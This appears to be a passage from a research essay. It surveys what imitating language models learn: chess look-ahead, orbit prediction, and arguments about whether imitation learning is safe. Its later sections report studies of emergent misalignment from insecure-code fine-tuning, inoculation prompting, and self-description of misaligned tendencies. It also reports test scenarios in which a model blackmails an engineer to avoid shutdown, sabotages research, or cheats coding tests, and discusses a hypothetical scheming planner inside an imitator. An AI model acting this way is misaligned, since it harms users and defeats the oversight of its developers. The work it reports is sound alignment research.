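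Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using several collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The models' probabilities separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and on the general collections better models tended to separate them better. But the theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should score lower than the rest, and the models usually gave them higher scores.

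The researchers then looked in books, news, reviews and other texts for redundant sentences, meaning those entailed by the preceding text. These made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. On a cautious estimate, speakers who behaved as the theory assumes would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis and state conclusions after giving the reasons. For example, one reviewer complained of a lemon in their beer, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon.

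Merrill, Wu and colleagues considered whether people repeat things in case a listener misses them, an idea similar to Bergen and Goodman's explanation of stress. A version of the test that allowed for this still gave the opposite of the predicted result. They think a more promising cause is that people explain things, since giving reasons first makes a conclusion easier to take in. They also acknowledge that the models' errors could have reversed the result. The original direction worked better for sentences that differ in words like "and" and "or".

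The reversal is a mild form of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The probabilities contained information about meaning, but anyone who interpreted them with the wrong theory of speakers would have drawn the opposite conclusions. The researchers needed labelled examples to learn which direction the test worked in.

The theorem shows that perfect probabilities contain enough information to recover entailment, however a system computes them, but not that the system has an internal state for entailment. Entailment also concerns what sentences mean in general, while communicative intent includes why someone says a particular sentence at a particular moment. A broader result from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen comes closer to intent. It shows that one can in principle recover any relation between meanings if differences in meaning change the probability of some text, though it doesn't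 provide a method for doing so.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can test whether an imitator contains a planner by examining its internal states. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) does this with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the researchers studied the network alone, which processes a board once and gives each legal move a probability. Its developers had trained it to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, but not the steps of those searches, so it is close to a behavioural clone of a planner.

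Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White has to sacrifice a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should have some record of the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this by copying internal states between two runs of the network, one on a puzzle and one on a slightly altered board. They replaced the network's state for one square in the puzzle run with its state for that square in the altered run. At one stage of processing, doing this for the square where the player's own next piece would land, two moves later, was enough on average to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role would have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

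They also found that part of the network often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in that part to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, seriously weakened the network's preference for the right answer in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified where the later move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

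This is good evidence that an imitator can learn some of the planning behind the behaviour it copies. Andreas had pointed out that planning programs often search for as long as the problem requires, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do in general. A compact planning rule may therefore still be hard for a network to carry out, but Leela's 15 layers were enough for some planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

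But the puzzles are exceptional. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the 900,000 they started with, mostly because the weaker network could already solve the rest. They don't claim the network looks ahead in every position. The network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the same network ends up giving the right move little probability, and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. Audio-language models have a similar problem when they represent a speaker's tone without using it in their answers.

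In chess, both players always want to win, so the network never has to infer a player's goal, which is the part of the problem that matters most for speech. The evidence supports the claim that a network can represent a plan for a known goal, but a voice model also has to infer which mistake the speaker wants to correct.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits well enough to predict them, and Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance. The researchers trained a network about the same size as Leela's to predict positions in ten million simulated solar systems. On orbits that weren't in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

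Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law would learn this easily. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One contained a mass but not the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

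The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit around a much heavier sun. A network that sees only positions may therefore have little information about the mass, which could explain some of the bad predictions. But a network that used Newton's law should at least have predicted weaker forces at greater distances.

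The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones, but when one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in a way that left the legal moves unchanged. It had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost other details.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit network failed and argues that a network's *inductive biases*, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, guide which model of the world it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed the design of a network trained on orbits and recovered Newton's law from it. A network can predict accurately without learning the underlying explanation, but it may learn that explanation if its design suits the problem.

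The chess and orbit results fit together if imitators learn the underlying process only where shortcuts fail. In the hard chess puzzles, a weaker network's shortcuts gave the wrong move. In the simulated solar systems, the planets didn't affect each other, so a network could predict every orbit from its shape without calculating a force. The orbit network also did well on new solar systems, which is a problem for the premise that accurate prediction in new situations requires the structure of the original process. However, those systems were new only in ways that its shortcuts could handle.

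Representing the colleague's mistake would therefore be more useful to a voice if its training data included many cases like "Did the manager or the assistant book the flight?", where accenting the new word doesn't work.

### From containing a planner to having a goal

Krueger worries that an imitator will learn a slightly wrong version of people's planning. Suppose walkers never plan more than half an hour ahead and every recorded walk is shorter than that. A planner with no time limit makes the same predictions for these walks and may be simpler to describe. An imitator that learned the unlimited version could behave very differently on a longer task. Krueger thinks such a system might adopt dangerous intermediate goals, but accepts that the errors could be harmless, or that developers could restrict imitators to designs that can't plan.

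Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute six related arguments that advanced imitators of people would cause human extinction. One is Krueger's, which, as they read it, says that an imitator will settle on "do this optimally" because it is a simpler idea than "do this as a person would". They reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, which are full of people planning imperfectly. A model in which people usually plan like people but occasionally plan perfectly would be more complicated than one in which they always plan like people. No human has ever taken control of the world to make sure of finishing a task, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly.

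This is a strong reply to the idea that an imitator would plan perfectly. It is weaker against Krueger's own example, because its two planners differ only in situations the recordings don't include. A large enough collection, however, would probably include long projects that people planned badly or gave up, which would be evidence against the unlimited planner. So the disagreement depends on how well the data cover the situations where people will use the system.

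Cohen and Hutter also answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and only produces a plan. To predict the emails of somebody who is buying computers, an imitator might plan the purchase. It would still buy nothing unless something sent the emails, and the routine's only goal is the one it is given for that prediction.

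Cohen and Hutter make a related point about an imitator that contains a scheming planner, which copies people during training so that it can follow its own goal later. During training, the planner would do nothing useful except approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts people, so further training should replace it with something simpler that always approves. They are less confident of this argument than of their others because it depends on the network's design.

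Their conclusion applies only to systems trained purely to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all leading language models as systems that learn to earn rewards and are penalised for diverging too far from a model that only predicts.

Even a pure imitator can look as if it pursues the demonstrator's goal. If a correction fails, a good imitator will try again in other words, because a person would. An imitator and a system that pursued the goal would behave differently if people's usual ways of correcting a particular colleague never worked. The imitator would keep failing as people do, while the other system would look for a way that nobody in the recordings had tried.

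## What models infer about why an example was given

Suppose two language models are trained on the same answers, but the prompts give different reasons for those answers. If the models learned only the behaviour, they should later act alike on questions that mention neither reason. If they act differently, the stated reasons must have affected what they learned.

The reason may have caused such a difference by changing what the behaviour implies about whoever produces it. Or, because the reason is part of the input, the model may have learned to behave that way only when a similar reason appears. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also have to test the model on questions that resemble the training requests.

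### Insecure code for a class

Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this *emergent misalignment*, where *misaligned* means acting against the values the developers tried to give the model.

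For comparison, they also trained one model to answer the same requests with secure code, and another to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues reasoned that the legitimate request accounts for the insecure code without any malicious intention.

To illustrate that inference with made-up numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a programmer is malicious. A malicious programmer slips a flaw into half of their programs, and a well-meaning one leaves a flaw in one program in twenty by mistake. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so three of them raise the probability of malice to 91%. If the users had asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, and the probability would still be 1%.

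Later experiments reproduced the effect, though its size varies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after training on the same insecure programs, GPT-4.1 also misbehaves on a wide range of questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got worse by 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment test and by 23.1 on deception. The paper suggests that the model may treat undisclosed flaws as something close to deceit. It also cites other researchers who found little or no effect in Qwen3-32B.

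The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a larger effect than obviously wrong advice, as one would expect if subtle errors look more deliberate, but the difference was small.

Dubiński and colleagues retested the class-request model. The GPT-4.1 version was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions. When they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, including one that said women belong in the kitchen. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

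This weakens the original explanation. Someone who had written flawed code to help a teacher would have no reason to become sexist whenever a class was mentioned. For GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have worked partly as an excuse for the behaviour and partly as a cue for when to produce it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea as a remedy. Developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave out the request when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

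A model trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code still learned to write insecure code, but it very rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. A similar-looking prompt about writing code that didn't mention errors failed to prevent the misalignment, so the effect depends on the prompt's meaning.

That meaning can even come from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who used capitals.

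Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already makes an answer likely, the training penalty is small, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This explanation doesn't require the model to work out anybody's purpose.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for it. They measured how strongly different prompts drew out an unwanted behaviour before training, and how well the same prompts protected against it during training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, they trained Qwen 2 on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. None of their prompts had made the untrained model cheat, yet two of the four led it to write more correct programs after training than before,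 even though every training example was a cheat. They think the prompts failed to draw out cheating because this version of Qwen hadn't learned to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why the prompts protected it.

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better as an inoculation than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

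The unwanted behaviour can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual formatting as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always stopped this, but when the researchers used the prompt again after training, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect.

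The model seems to have partly learned the prompt's wording as a cue for the odd answers. If it had understood the prompt as a reason for giving them, it shouldn't also give them when the prompt says the opposite.

Training a model on answers it wrote itself reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on deliberately wrong trivia answers. After training on its own answers, the model was misaligned 11.6% of the time when given the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers, and never when given a prompt with the opposite meaning. This matters in practice because, as they report, Anthropic has used inoculation to train its own models, probably on answers those models generated. To limit which prompts trigger the unwanted behaviour, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation prompt only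 to examples that contain that behaviour and giving the clean examples a variety of other prompts, including ones that forbid it.

### Describing a tendency nobody named

If training conveys something about a behaviour's purpose, a model might be able to report it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a tendency without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model that had learned to choose risky gambles over safe payments described itself as risk-seeking.

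Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. The third was a game in which the model had to get somebody to say a secret word without saying it first. Afterwards, they asked the model which word it wanted the person to say. They also tried replacing fine-tuning with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched the training.

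| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning throughout the model | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The researchers searched for a vector that made the desired training answers more likely. The vector they found also changed how the model described itself, so the behaviour and the description seem to share a cause. The vectors were also specific to the task. One for risky choices led a model to call its code insecure at most 22% of the time.

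Researchers interpret such results differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these reports depend on the model's access to its own internal states, and cites an earlier steering-vector experiment as evidence that they are at least partly introspective. But a vector that made all risk-related output more likely would affect both the gambles and the word "risky", even if the model never examined itself. The secret-word game is harder to explain this way, because a simple pull towards "ring" would make the model say the word and lose. This is modest evidence that the model represents a target and can sometimes name it.

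A model can also describe its own changed behaviour poorly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked versions of GPT-4.1 to rate themselves before misalignment, after it and after corrective training. In this study, though, the ratings followed the models' measured harmfulness fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 models.

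*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a more mixed result with Qwen 2.5. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice answered that they resembled a misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. The model trained on insecure code always answered that it resembled an aligned AI, although it gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the test questions when it attempted each ten times. When asked to pick out its own answers, it recognised 97% of the fairly harmless ones but only 14% of the very harmful ones.

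These findings are compatible with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, because a model may report that its code has flaws and still describe itself as well-meaning. In Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis, harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to almost unrelated patterns in the models' internal states. Self-description after fine-tuning is therefore some evidence that a model represents a tendency, but unreliable evidence about the goal behind it.

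Training models to report on themselves may not solve this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that such training could create a mechanism for one task without revealing any general ability. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour did better on a discrimination test, partly because the training had made their behaviour more like that of other models.

### Training on the reasons

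Developers can also state the reason for an example instead of leaving the model to infer it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on conversations expressing these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

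Because the cheese conversations were identical, they couldn't have caused the difference by themselves. They did strengthen it, since copies trained only on the documents showed weaker preferences. The experiment is clear evidence that a stated reason can shape how a model generalises from behaviour. But the documents supplied that reason, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have inferred it from the conversations alone.

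Anthropic tried something similar on a safety problem. In one of its tests, an AI system working for a fictional company learns that the company plans to shut it down, and can blackmail an engineer to prevent this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations. For a second set, they used instructions to produce answers that discussed the ethics of the situation, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant took the same action in both sets. They averaged misalignment rates over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

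| Further training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice set is the most informative because the assistant itself never faces a temptation in it. Although it was 28 times smaller than the larger set of refusals, the model trained on it did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. That result is hard to explain as memorisation of what to do in the blackmail scenario.

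The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because adding them also changed other qualities of the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misalignment rate rose to 19%, even though the first drafts were already meant to follow those principles and presumably gave reasons too. The rewriting may have helped by improving the reasoning, or it may have improved something else.

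Li and colleagues used a similar test with Qwen models. Training on documents that explained the intended principles, then on example conversations, reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%. With enough conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

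They also compared explanations with more detailed rules. Models that had learned only five basic rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the basic rules, 12% with many added subrules and 2% with explanations of the same length.

Training on behaviour alone can still generalise widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5% of the final stage of training. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated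 to health.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are compatible, since the two companies used different models, methods and tests. A model can also learn much more from scores for many traits in many situations than from one kind of refusal. If the rewarded answers in a medical conversation and an engineering one have only honesty in common, a model can learn honesty without anyone explaining it. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't test whether adding reasons would have helped further.

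OpenAI has since put more weight on understanding. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, states that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet this standard and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

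### A familiar type of author

A model might generalise in all these ways without inferring any particular intent. Weckauff and colleagues describe the *persona selection model*, which is close to Andreas's view of language models as models of the people who wrote their training text. In this theory, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training selects one. Training on insecure code makes a malicious or sarcastic character more likely, and that character also gives bad medical advice.

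This would explain why the misalignment is so broad. A person who found 6,000 sabotaged programs might suspect a plan to break into the users' computers, but that suspicion wouldn't lead them to expect praise for Nazis. The model seems to have learned much more about what sort of author would write the code than about the author's purpose.

Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned even when they trained it on harmless examples, which expressed unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still infers malicious intent from these answers. A simpler possibility is that people who claim to have such tastes online are often trying to provoke, so the model learns to write like a provocative author.

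The character a model adopts can depend on the subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. None were when the user said they were bored on a road trip. An association between fish and a malicious author would explain this difference, whereas no sensible theory of the poisoner's aims would make fishing trips relevant.

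The theory also fits some of Anthropic's results. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the good behaviour belonged partly to the Claude character. Fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misalignment, although they weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues included the characters' inner thoughts so that the stories would convey reasons as well as actions, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

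However, a single malicious character can't explain Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model, which behaved harmfully but called itself aligned. They point out that the theory doesn't predict how consistent a selected character will be. This makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any pattern of behaviour to some character.

A better test would compare two purposes that the same kind of person might have. One group of users could ask for insecure code to show students what to look for, and another to find out whether a scanning program catches hidden flaws. Both purposes are well-meaning, and the answers could be identical. A separate model would be trained on each group's conversations, and both models would then be asked for new examples of insecure code with no reason given. If the first model wrote flaws that were easy to learn from and the second wrote flaws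 that were hard to detect, training would have conveyed more than a type of author.

The booking sentence requires this more specific inference. The same helpful speaker may correct "the assistant" in one conversation and "a hotel" in the next, so knowing the type of speaker isn't enough to determine which word to stress.
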